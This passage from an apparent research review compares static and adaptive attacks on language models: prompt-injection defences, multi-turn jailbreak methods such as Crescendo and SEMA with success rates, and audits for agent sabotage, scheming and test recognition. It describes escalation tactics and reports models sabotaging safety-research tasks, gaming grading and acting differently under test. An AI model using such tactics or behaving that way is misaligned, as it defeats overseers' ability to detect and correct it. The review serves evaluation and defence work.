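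He and colleagues attribute the failures to what the defences examine. A filter trained on injections that sound like commands can miss a command that the attacker rewrites as an ordinary description. MELON looks for a particular pattern in the agent's behaviour, which an attacker can avoid producing. Neither defence checks whether the agent's next action serves the user's task, which stays the same however the attacker words the injection.

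Their own defence, RETA, trains the agent to reason about that question before it acts. Another model generates the training attacks and earns a reward for variety as well as success, so that the agent does not learn to recognise only one style. On Qwen, the best fixed attack against RETA succeeded in 3.3% of cases and the best adaptive one in 7.5%. The agent completed 56% of user tasks under adaptive attack, compared with 58% without a defence. The 7.5% is three successes in 40 cases, so the true rate for these attackers could be as high as 20%, and stronger attackers might do better.

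### A defence that lost only seven points

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports a much smaller gap. In the paper's design, the model first rewrites text from less trusted sources as plain statements of fact, which is meant to remove any commands. It then receives the rewritten text with labels showing how far to trust each source. A program outside the model decides which task to carry out and whether to allow an action.

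Shkolnikov tested the design with Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google. With the design, the model resisted 94% of the fixed attacks, compared with 27% without it. For the adaptive test, a larger Gemma model wrote and revised the attacks in 30 scenarios, and the defence resisted 87%. The attack success rate therefore rose from 6% with fixed attacks to 13% with adaptive ones.

Thirty scenarios are too few to establish a gap of this size. The 95% confidence interval for the 87% figure runs from 70% to 95%, which includes the result for the fixed attacks. The type of fixed attack made about as much difference, since the defence resisted only 89% of the attacks built from AgentDojo's templates.

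The attacker also had a budget of only ten. If this means ten attempts per scenario, a blind attacker with an independent 6% chance on each attempt would succeed at least once in 46% of scenarios, far more than the measured 13%. Either the remaining weaknesses were concentrated in a few scenarios, or the attacking model used its attempts badly.

The experiment included a rough test of the knowledge effect. One attacker worked with a reconstructed copy of the rewriting step, while a second saw only the system's answers and a judge's verdict on whether each attempt had worked. Each succeeded in 13% of scenarios. A third attacker, which could coordinate text across several sources, succeeded in none of 30. Since it could also have used a single source, its failure probably reflects a poor search.

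In these tests, an attack succeeded if it changed the text of an answer, for instance by making the model write a haiku instead of a summary. It did not have to make an agent send money or delete a file, so the 13% is not comparable with success rates on AgentDojo. All 12 attempts to trigger an unauthorised action failed. The outside program chooses actions using only trusted inputs, and Shkolnikov proved that untrusted text cannot change its choice. The gap for unauthorised actions should therefore be zero as long as the program works as designed and labels every source correctly.

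### One competition counted in several ways

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants attacked 13 models doing simulated jobs such as sorting email, fixing code and operating a website. Participants knew which harmful action they had to cause and could see the conversation up to the point where the agent would read their text. After each attempt they saw the agent's response and could revise the text. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause the action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final message to the user.

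After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, a rate of 3.2%. Participants chose to submit about one in four attempts for a verdict, and 12.8% of these submissions succeeded. The rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison between these two models depends heavily on whether success is measured per attempt or per submission.

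| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios in which any attempt succeeded | 13 of 37 (35%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| Did anyone ever succeed? | Yes | Yes |

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model failed at least once, so none of them is immune. The models still differed sharply. Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable as Claude per attempt and about three times as vulnerable per scenario. For someone choosing between models, these differences are more useful than the fact that all of them failed.

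The number of attempts also affects the measures differently. More attempts could only have raised the number of broken scenarios, but could have raised or lowered the success rate per attempt. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude, an average of 324 per scenario. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in about 80% of scenarios, but the actual figure was 35%. The uneven spread of attempts across scenarios may explain part of this difference, but it also suggests that some scenarios were much harder than others.

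The success rate also depended on whether an attack had to be hidden from the user to count. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of those, so the rate would have been nearly twice as high if concealment had not been required.

The competition had no fixed attacker for comparison, so it can't measure the gap between static and adaptive attacks. For every model, total successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with some faster periods that may have followed the discovery of an effective method. Attackers without feedback would also succeed at a steady rate, but so could participants who learned from feedback and moved on to harder scenarios after each success. The pattern is therefore weak evidence about the value of feedback.

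Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on this kind of single-turn vulnerability, because real attackers would know less about the conversation and the agent's tools. A different group of attackers could still find more vulnerabilities. The rates also cannot be compared with those from Jain and colleagues' experiment, which are per battle rather than per attempt.

### Success rates by number of attempts

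Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on testing and safety, with each new model. Several show how the success of prompt injections grows with the number of attempts. The table gives the cards' figures as the technology news sites The Decoder and VentureBeat reported them.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
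| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 10 | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan general injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan general injection test | 15 | 2.0% |

The figures for Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, give the fullest picture of how attack success rises with repeated attempts, from 4.7% after one to 63% after 100. They come from the Gray Swan benchmark, which Anthropic's model card lists separately from its tests against adaptive attackers, so the increase may be mostly due to the number of attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate would rise more, to 38% after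 ten and 99% after 100.

The earlier formula for uneven difficulty fits better. Between 10 and 100 attempts, the share of unbroken goals fell from 66.4% to 37%, so α is about 0.25. If that trend continued, attackers would succeed on about 79% of goals within 1,000 attempts. A card that reported only the single-attempt rate would omit most of this risk.

The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but reached a 78.6% success rate on a graphical interface without safeguards and 57.1% with them. It also reports that an adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. A stronger attacker, rather than a weaker model, could explain the higher rate.

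Opus 5, released in July 2026, did better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the true rate for the same attackers could be as high as 2.3%. In Gray Swan's test, which was not limited to browsers, attackers with 15 attempts still succeeded 2.0% of the time.

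## Does adapting within a conversation matter for multi-turn manipulation?

In a chat, an attacker can read each reply before writing the next message, which someone who plants an email usually cannot do. Attacks spread over several turns often succeed where a single message fails, but the evidence does not show that adaptation is generally the reason. Attackers trained to write the whole conversation in advance have matched or beaten most of those that respond to the target. Reading the replies seems to help most against targets that the attacker did not train on.

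### Many turns without adaptation

A long conversation can help even an attacker who never reads the replies. Zhang and colleagues explain in their MT-JailBench work that in many multi-turn attacks, the early turns only establish a harmless context or collect related information, and the attack needs a harmful answer at the end. A fixed script can do this, and its last question may look innocent unless it is read with the earlier turns.

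Feng and colleagues tested the effect of the number of turns alone by training versions of SEMA, their open-loop attacker, with limits of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 turns. Success against a small Qwen model was highest with a limit of seven. None of these attackers saw a reply during the attack, so feedback within the conversation cannot explain the improvement. The total length of the scripts followed the same pattern as success, so the amount of text may explain part of the improvement. Feng and colleagues suspect that success fell at ten turns because their 3-billion-parameter attacker was too weak to write good scripts of that length.

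Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared scripts from *MultiBreak*, their benchmark of 10,389 scripted conversations, with single messages from ADV-LLM, a trained attacker, on the same harmful requests. The scripts' lead grew with the number of turns, but the comparison favours the scripts because they had kept only those that worked on other models.

An adaptive attacker can change its strategy as well as its wording. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, describes an attacker that updates its strategy at each turn and then writes a message to carry it out. After a refusal, the attacker might rephrase the same request or switch from a fictional story to an academic question. A scripted attacker makes all these choices before the first message.

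The way a study counts successes can also favour one kind of attack. *SoK* counts a success if the judge's score reaches a threshold at any turn within the budget, while the SEMA experiments count only the last reply. In the *SEMA-Auto* paper, Feng and colleagues argue that counting a success at any of *N* turns produces something like ASR@*N*, because each reply is another chance to succeed. To show that extra turns achieve more than extra attempts would, a multi-turn attack scored this way therefore has to beat a single-message attacker with *N* attempts.

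### How scripts break down and adaptive attackers drift

A script breaks down when the target's reply does not fit the next line. Suppose the third message thanks the target for its explanation and asks for more detail. If the target refused to explain, the message makes no sense, and the refusal remains in the context for the rest of the conversation. A five-turn script has four places where this can happen. If each reply independently has a 90% chance of fitting the next line, all four will fit only 66% of the time.

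Song and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate how naturally whole conversations flowed, from 0 to 1. Their scripts scored 0.95 with GPT-4.1-mini as the target but 0.71 with Llama-3.1-8B. They observed that GPT-4.1-mini rarely refuses and continues the conversation even after a warning, whereas Llama gives short refusals that leave little to follow up. ActorAttack, which they describe as generating its attacks on the fly, also scored lower with Llama, but the drop was smaller, from 0.88 to 0.76.

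How well a multi-turn attack recovers from a refusal depends on the target model. *Not All Turns Matter* tracked refusals in the first two turns of five-turn attacks and found that attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover, but those on gpt-oss-20b rarely did. If an attack cannot recover, seeing the refusal helps the attacker only if they can start a new conversation.

An adaptive attacker can always write something that fits the last reply, but it may drift from its goal. Feng and colleagues give the example of a conversation that starts with how to break into someone's computer and ends with the ethics of hacking. In their paper on the automated attack *AutoAdv*, Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025) warn of a similar drift from asking how to hack a hospital to asking about famous attacks on hospitals. The target answers without refusing, but the attacker learns nothing harmful.

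An attack can look much more successful than it is when the conversation drifts away from the original request. On gpt-oss-20b, ActorAttack succeeded on 88.3% of AdvBench requests when replies without refusal phrases counted as successes, but on only 6.5% when a language model checked whether the reply met the request. In one conversation, the attack was meant to obtain a tutorial on identity theft but ended by asking how a famous impostor had influenced modern security.

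Attackers can also drift for reasons other than following the target's replies. In that experiment, Feng and colleagues had switched off the optional step in which ActorAttack revises its messages, so the drift probably came from its original plan. SEMA also drifted when its training reward ignored the goal. Removing the reward term for staying on topic lowered its average success rate from 67.5% to 50.4%. When the reward depended only on avoiding refusals, the attacker learned to ask harmless questions and never succeeded.

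### Human testers, Crescendo and AutoAdv

The best-known evidence for adaptation comes from human testers. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had experienced testers attack four defences through a chat interface, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. They compared the testers with six automated single-turn attacks. In the combined figure for the automated attacks, a request counts as broken if any of the six succeeded.

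| Defence | Human testers | Six automated attacks combined | PAIR alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 29.6% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developers' test) | 0% (developers' test) |

The human testers had success rates above 70% against three of the four defences. PAIR also reads the target's replies, but it starts a new conversation for each attempt, and it did far worse. Reading the replies was therefore not enough to match the human testers' results.

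The testers had several other advantages. Up to three people worked independently on each request, for up to 30 minutes each, with no limit on messages and a choice of three temperature settings. Most had already tested at least three leading models before release. But the scoring was slightly stricter for them, because a human jailbreak needed approval from two people and GPT-4o, while an automated one needed approval from one person and GPT-4o.

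About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. This does not show that single messages would have failed, because the testers could use as many turns as they liked and favoured tactics that needed several. Li and colleagues suggest a follow-up experiment that restricts testers to one turn.

The testers' comments help show how they used feedback. RR produced gibberish when certain words came up, and one such reply spoiled the rest of the conversation. A tester would ask simple questions to find out which words caused this, then start a new conversation with other terms. A script written in advance could not have contained that information. Testers could recover more easily with DERTA, often persuading it to help after a refusal. One tester's favourite tactic against CYGNET almost never worked on LAT, so the tester had to find another. The human results therefore reflect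 adaptation within conversations, restarts, and growing knowledge of each defence.

*Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Crescendo, a gradually escalating attack, automates this kind of conversation and needs no training. Reddy and colleagues report that Crescendo outperformed earlier methods by up to 61% on GPT-4 and 71% on Gemini-Pro. When the earlier method sends only one message, Crescendo differs from it in the number of turns as well as in the use of replies. Its success also varies widely by target. In *Not All Turns Matter*, Crescendo succeeded on 64% of HarmBench requests against Qwen2.5-7B, 23% against Llama-3.1-8B and 11% against gpt-oss-20b.

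AutoAdv uses Grok-3-mini to disguise a harmful request, read the target's reply and write a follow-up if the attempt fails. Against Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with up to five. Reddy and colleagues attribute the increase to adaptation, but the attack stops as soon as the judge counts a reply as a success, so allowing five turns also gives the attack more chances to succeed. Five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time.

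Some requests are harder than others, so five blind attempts would probably score below 88%. Adaptation may therefore have contributed something, but Reddy and colleagues did not run five blind attempts, so we can't tell how much. AutoAdv also learns between conversations, by recording which kinds of prompt have worked on earlier requests and adjusting its own temperature accordingly.

### SEMA's scripts against adaptive attacks

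The SEMA experiments suggest the opposite. The main version of this script-writing attacker was a Llama-3.1-8B model trained by reinforcement learning against another copy of the same model. It went through 416 AdvBench requests three times, writing 28 scripts of up to seven turns for each request on each pass, for a total of about 35,000 practice conversations.

The table gives the share of AdvBench requests on which each attack succeeded with one attempt, according to the stricter of the paper's two main judges.

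| Attack | How it prepares its messages | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | Trained to write scripts | 79.9% | 77.2% | 83.3% | 80.1% |
| ADV-LLM | Trained to write single messages | 68.1% | 63.7% | 6.7% | 46.2% |
| Crescendo | Responds to the target | 36.0% | 35.2% | 48.5% | 39.9% |
| Jigsaw Puzzle | Fixed multi-turn recipe | 22.9% | 36.7% | 58.7% | 39.4% |
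| X-Teaming | Plans, then revises | 39.4% | 24.2% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| GOAT | Responds to the target | 27.5% | 8.5% | 31.9% | 22.6% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | Plans, then revises | 20.0% | 21.0% | 22.3% | 21.1% |
| Chain of Attack | Plans, then revises | 11.2% | 11.0% | 13.1% | 11.7% |
| ActorAttack | Plans (revision switched off) | 8.8% | 9.2% | 13.3% | 10.4% |

SEMA was trained on most of the AdvBench requests, but this does not seem to have inflated its results much. Its success rate was similar on the requests that Feng and colleagues held back. On HarmBench, which was not used in training, SEMA's success rate averaged 75.0%, compared with 55.1% for ADV-LLM and 40.9% for Crescendo.

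The table gives limited evidence about adaptation because none of the attacks adapted during the measured runs. Feng and colleagues first ran each interactive attack against GPT-4.1-mini, or GPT-4o for X-Teaming, then sent the attacker's messages unchanged to every target. Against Qwen and Llama, Crescendo was therefore a replay of a conversation with a different model. The 48.5% on GPT-4.1-mini also comes from a replay, and the model's replies would not have exactly matched the original ones because it generates them partly at random. A mismatch between models cannot explain SEMA's 35-point lead on GPT-4.1-mini, but a live Crescendo attack might have narrowed it.

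However, replay may not have lowered Crescendo's success rate much. *Not All Turns Matter*, in which the attack seems to have responded to each target directly, reports lower success rates on HarmBench than Feng and colleagues got from their replays: 22.6% against 34.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, and 10.7% against 35.2% on gpt-oss-20b. Messages written for a cooperative model may keep moving toward the attack's goal, while a live conversation with a stricter model runs into refusals. The two papers used the same classifier to judge success but different attacking models and possibly different turn limits. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, avoids comparing published multi-turn success rates because of differences like these.

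SEMA's training also gave it an advantage over its rivals. Feng and colleagues built two other open-loop attackers from the same starting model without reinforcement learning. One learned by imitating its own successful scripts, and the other by comparing successful scripts with failed ones. These attackers averaged 31.0% and 23.3% on AdvBench, both below Crescendo's 39.9%. Planning the whole conversation in advance was therefore not enough to beat Crescendo, and reinforcement learning accounts for most of SEMA's lead.

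SEMA's lead also shrank against a harder target, gpt-oss-20b. A version of SEMA succeeded on 36.0% of AdvBench requests, compared with 21.2% for Crescendo, but both succeeded on 15.1% of HarmBench requests. Under a more lenient judge, SEMA's success rate on HarmBench rose from about 42% with one script per request to 83% with ten. The ten scripts differed, but none used information from earlier failures.

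*MultiBreak* provides a second case in which scripts beat interactive attacks. With one attempt per request on GPT-4.1-mini, its scripts succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 49.9% for X-Teaming and 38.0% for ActorAttack. On Llama-3.1-8B, where the scripts fit the model's replies less well, they still succeeded 62.1% of the time, and neither interactive attack exceeded 42%.

The advantage here comes partly from selection. Song and colleagues had several models generate scripts, tested each script on four open models, and kept those that succeeded in at least three quarters of the checks. They also rewrote some borderline scripts and retrained the generators on the successes. A single attempt with such a script therefore draws on many earlier attempts against other models, while X-Teaming and ActorAttack had only one attempt each. Llama Guard, the judge in the comparison, had also helped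 select the scripts. This could have favoured scripts that produce harmless replies it wrongly flags as harmful, although it made no such errors on GPT-4.1-mini's replies in a sample that people checked by hand.

### The same training with and without replies

A fairer test would give an adaptive attacker the same kind of training as SEMA. *Not All Turns Matter* did this in separate experiments, training attackers that read every reply with reinforcement learning on AdvBench requests. Some of its tests were similar enough to SEMA's to compare the results. All the figures below are for attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, using the same 159 HarmBench requests and the same classifier as the judge. The attackers trained with reinforcement learning also had Llama-3.1-8B as their target during training.

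| Attacker's starting model | Reads replies | Training | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | None | 23.1% | *Not All Turns Matter* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Imitation of successful scripts | 20.8% | Feng and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | Reinforcement learning | 69.8% | Feng and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | Reinforcement learning | 71.5% | *Not All Turns Matter* |
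| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | Reinforcement learning with credit for each turn | 79.7% | *Not All Turns Matter* |

Reinforcement learning made a difference of nearly 50 points for both kinds of attacker. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the attacker that read replies did only 1.7 points better than the one that did not, or about three requests. Most of the other differences between the experiments favoured the adaptive attacker. Its conversation ended at the first successful turn, and its training reward came from the same classifier that later judged it. However, SEMA's attacker could take up to seven turns, compared with five for the adaptive one.

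This fits the *SEMA-Auto* results described earlier. Reading the replies gave no advantage on the Llama model that both attackers had trained against, but it gave a large advantage on an unfamiliar model.

Adapting to the target's replies does not fully make up for having trained against a different model. In *Not All Turns Matter*, an adaptive attacker trained only against gpt-oss-20b succeeded on 56.0% of requests against Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 79.7% for one trained against Llama itself.

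### Which turns a successful attack needs

The attacker that reached 79.7% on Llama-3.1-8B was trained with a method that gives each turn its own share of the credit for a success. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards every message in a successful conversation equally, including those that made no difference. To find out which ones mattered, *Not All Turns Matter* removed one earlier message and its reply from the conversation, kept the attacker's last message unchanged, and had the target answer it again. The credit for turn $t$ is

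$$c_t = r(x_0, y_T) - r(x_0, y_T^{(-t)}).$$

Here $x_0$ is the harmful request, $y_T$ is the original final reply, and $y_T^{(-t)}$ is the final reply without turn $t$. The judge's score $r$ measures how harmful the reply is, so a turn gets more credit if removing it makes the final reply safer.

In successful attacks, removing a single turn made the final reply safe 47.1% of the time, and the attack still worked the other 52.9%. In failed attacks, removing a turn made no difference 94.1% of the time and made the attack succeed the other 5.9%.

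Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the target generates a new final reply each time. If an intact conversation would produce a harmful reply on only 80% of repeats, one turn in five would look necessary even if none was. Regenerating the final reply with every turn intact would show how often this happens. Two turns may also serve the same purpose, so that an attacker could drop either one but not both. The 52.9% therefore doesn't mean that an attacker could drop half of every conversation.

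The experiment shows that many turns contribute little, but it removes each message together with its reply, so it cannot show whether the attacker needed to read the replies. A researcher could test this by sending all the same attacker messages and having the target generate a new reply to each. If the attack still worked, the messages did not need to match the replies that had originally prompted them.

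In the paper, successful attacks usually began with harmless questions and became more harmful later. Failed ones often asked for too much too early or were still asking harmless questions near the end. A script can follow the successful pattern, but the right moment to escalate depends on the target. For example, gpt-oss-20b required a more cautious start than Qwen2.5-7B. An attacker can learn the timing by practicing on the target beforehand or by reading its replies during the attack.

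### Pressure to agree

Manipulation can also target a model's judgement, as when a user presses it to abandon a correct answer, praise poor work or support a delusion. A model is *sycophantic* if it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. The experiments above all concern harmful requests that a model should refuse, so they do not show how much adaptation matters for sycophancy. Measuring that would require testing the same model on the same questions with both a scripted user and a simulated one, played by a language model that reads the replies.

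The gap could well be smaller for simple pressure. A scripted user can say an answer is wrong, then repeat it more firmly, without knowing what the model replied. Adaptation should matter more when the model defends its answer with reasons, because a script cannot rebut an argument its author did not foresee. It should also matter in a conversation about a delusion, where a simulated user can build on what the model has just conceded, while a script may continue as if the model had accepted a belief it actually challenged.

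Simulated users can also drift from their role. If the target model explains its correct answer clearly, the language model playing the user may accept the explanation and stop pressing, which would make the target look more resistant to manipulation than it is. The evaluator would need to check that the simulated user stayed in its role in every conversation.

Scoring is simpler than for a jailbreak in one respect: with a factual question, the evaluator can compare each answer with the correct one and rely less on a fallible judge. But a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score, so the test also needs questions where the user is right and the model should give way. A model can also concede at one turn and return to the correct answer later. If it had an independent 4% chance of conceding at each turn, it would do so at least once in about a third of ten-turn conversations,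 even if the pressure had no cumulative effect. Reporting both the final answer and any earlier concession would distinguish a brief lapse from a lasting change.

A third group of conversations would help to isolate the effect of feedback. In these, the evaluator would send the target the simulated user's messages from another conversation about the same question. These messages would be as varied and persuasive as the ones the simulated user writes during a live conversation, but they would not respond to the target's replies. Any difference between this group and the live conversations would then come from reading the replies and not from better writing.

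## What is known about sabotage by agents and evasion of oversight?

In a sabotage test, the model itself may be the adversary and might defeat the people and programs that oversee it, whereas in jailbreak and prompt injection tests the adversary is someone outside the model. None of the studies described below ran scripted and adaptive sabotage tests on the same scenarios with the same number of attempts, so the size of the gap between static and adaptive results for sabotage is unknown.

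An agent commits *sabotage* when it deliberately undermines its task or a safeguard while appearing to cooperate, for example by adding a bug to the program that monitors it. It *evades oversight* when it stops its overseers from noticing or correcting what it does. *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT Sabotage Evaluations for Automated AI R&D* tests agents on machine-learning engineering and covers both behaviors, along with *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below one's ability.

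Other failures can look like sabotage. Anthropic distinguishes *agentic misalignment*, in which a model pursues its own motives against the user's instructions, from *harmful compliance*, in which the user asked for the harm. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) studies *overeagerness*, in which an agent oversteps its permissions while trying to do what the user wants.

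These distinctions limit what an adaptive tester can learn by applying more pressure. A jailbreak is a valid finding however much pressure it took, but sabotage tests are mostly meant to measure *propensity*, or how readily a model would sabotage its work when nobody asks it to. If a tester persuades the model to act as a saboteur, the failure rate rises but is weaker evidence of the model's own tendencies.

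### Who adapts to whom

An evaluator can adapt the scenario to the model, for example by trying a different approach after a refusal. The model can also adapt to the evaluator by behaving differently when it detects signs of a test. Training can also adapt the model to a monitor. If training penalises the misbehaviour that the monitor catches, undetected misbehaviour receives a higher reward, so training strengthens it.

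An evaluator is a closed-loop adversary, in the sense used so far, only if they adapt the scenario. In a scripted sabotage test, as in AgentDojo, the evaluator sets the files, tools and instructions in advance, and ordinary programs respond to the agent's actions. In an *audit*, another model, the auditor, writes the responses during the test. The auditor may adapt only to keep the simulation consistent, or also to steer the agent towards a failure.

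### Scripted tests on real code

*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a Google DeepMind post from May 2026, describes tests in the company's own alignment research code. The researchers gave Gemini models normal coding tasks that offered an opportunity for sabotage, and planted no vulnerabilities in the code. In one task, the model reviewed a series of changes that included an upgrade to a program for detecting scheming, which is the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. A scheming model would have had a reason to find an excuse to undo the upgrade.

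*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that none of the three Gemini models tested schemed under ordinary instructions. Because the tests could have been too insensitive to detect scheming, the researchers also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview hidden goals or prompts that encouraged it to act on its own. The model then schemed more often than the baseline in every test. Without a hidden goal, only two of the ten encouraging prompts led to any scheming, and only in that model.

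Google's results for a newer model were similar. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Argon did not interfere with safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

Fixed scenarios also make it easier to find out why a model misbehaved. Google DeepMind used an "investigator" agent to rebuild some of its audits as static environments, then change one element at a time. In one rebuilt scenario, Gemini was summarising a budget spreadsheet containing a recommendation to replace Gemini. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. The 6.2% can't be compared with the rate in the original audits, because the investigator kept revising each rebuilt scenario until the misbehaviour recurred reliably.

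### Audits run by another model

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, gives an auditor model a description of a scenario. The auditor plays the user and simulates the target model's tools, and a judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

The UK AI Security Institute built its sabotage tests on Petri. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the target worked as a research assistant inside an AI company and had to change, improve or monitor a model. The scenarios varied the purpose and method of the research, whether that model was the target itself, and whether a user was present. In most scenarios, the auditor was told to get the target to sabotage the task without the user noticing.

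Souly and colleagues found no confirmed cases of sabotage by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but the researchers checked some of these by hand and found only false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research, which is not sabotage because the overseer can see an open refusal.

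When a target refused or mentioned a test, the auditor could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again. One audit could contain several branches, so it creates the same counting problem as repeated jailbreak attempts. Souly and colleagues report results for the last branch, for any branch, and as an average over branches. The target tends to voice less suspicion of a test in the last branch, because the auditor may have abandoned the branches in which it did so.

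In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) adapted Petri to study sabotage by Gemini models in 17 scenarios. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs when the auditor only simulated the setting and watched, and in up to 8% when the auditor was told to provoke misbehaviour. Both auditors wrote their responses during the test, so the difference comes from the pressure they applied and does not measure the value of adapting.

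The audits found more misbehaviour than the scripted tests on Google's code, where the rate was zero under ordinary instructions. But the audits and the tests used different scenarios, and the choice of scenario can greatly affect the rate. In Lim and Neo's experiments, the share of runs with overeager behaviour ranged from 1% to 94%, and most of that variation came from the scenario.

Automated audits can also miss sabotage. In an experiment by Anthropic, a human auditor with automated tools correctly identified which three of five models were saboteurs. The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three, although the saboteurs made no attempt to hide. Small samples also add uncertainty. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* reports no egregious scheming by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 160 audits for code sabotage, but the true rate in those scenarios could still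 be nearly 2%.

Some evidence of sabotage has since emerged. According to SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an OpenAI report, GPT-6 Astra completed 40% fewer tasks presented as safety research than as capabilities research, and monitors reading its reasoning did not flag this. A fixed test can find this kind of sabotage, because comparing two ways of presenting a task doesn't require an auditor that reacts to the model.

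### When the model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. If it recognises a share *q* of runs as tests, the measured failure rate is

$$q\,f_{\text{test}} + (1-q)\,f_{\text{real}},$$

where $f_{\text{test}}$ is its failure rate when it thinks the situation is a test and $f_{\text{real}}$ its rate when it thinks the situation is real. Suppose a model sabotages 4% of the tasks it believes are real and none that it believes are tests. If it recognises 75% of scripted tests and 25% of audits, the measured rates are 1% and 3%. The audits would seem three times as effective even if the auditor's adaptation had drawn out no sabotage at all. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, an evaluator would need about 760 runs in each format.

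Models often mention that they may be in a test. In the UK institute's scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases with reasoning switched on and 26.5% without, and the pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% and 12.7%. These rates do not equal *q*, because Souly and colleagues found that a model would often mention a test and later treat the situation as real, and a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all six open-weight models examined, a simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from real ones using only the models' internal activations.

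Models can come to recognize evaluations more often during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a training run in which recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of the model.

The evidence on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, reports an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognising tests. Misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%, although suppressing the features may have affected more than recognition. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which stated recognition had little effect on behaviour. Google DeepMind found that recognising a test usually made Gemini act more safely, but that Gemini sometimes misbehaved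 because it took the scenario for a test of its ability to deceive.

### Are adaptive audits easier to recognise?

An auditor that invents an environment can make mistakes that show the model that it is being tested. In one of Lim and Neo's audits, the model Kimi K3 wrote that an identifier the auditor had made up looked like a "fake mocked value". A scripted test built from real files avoids such mistakes, but it can't be adjusted if the model becomes suspicious.

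Researchers often measure a test's realism by showing a judge model one test transcript and one real transcript and asking which is real. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) raised this rate from 4.6% to 32.8% by giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code (*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*). Lim and Neo cut recorded coding sessions partway through and had an auditor continue them. The continuations had a win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits built from scratch.

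The auditor adapted in all of these tests, so adaptation does not by itself make a test easy to recognise. Whether the test uses real material seems to matter more. However, the measure is imperfect. *Measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile* reports that the same transcript can win or lose depending on whether the judge sees it first or second.

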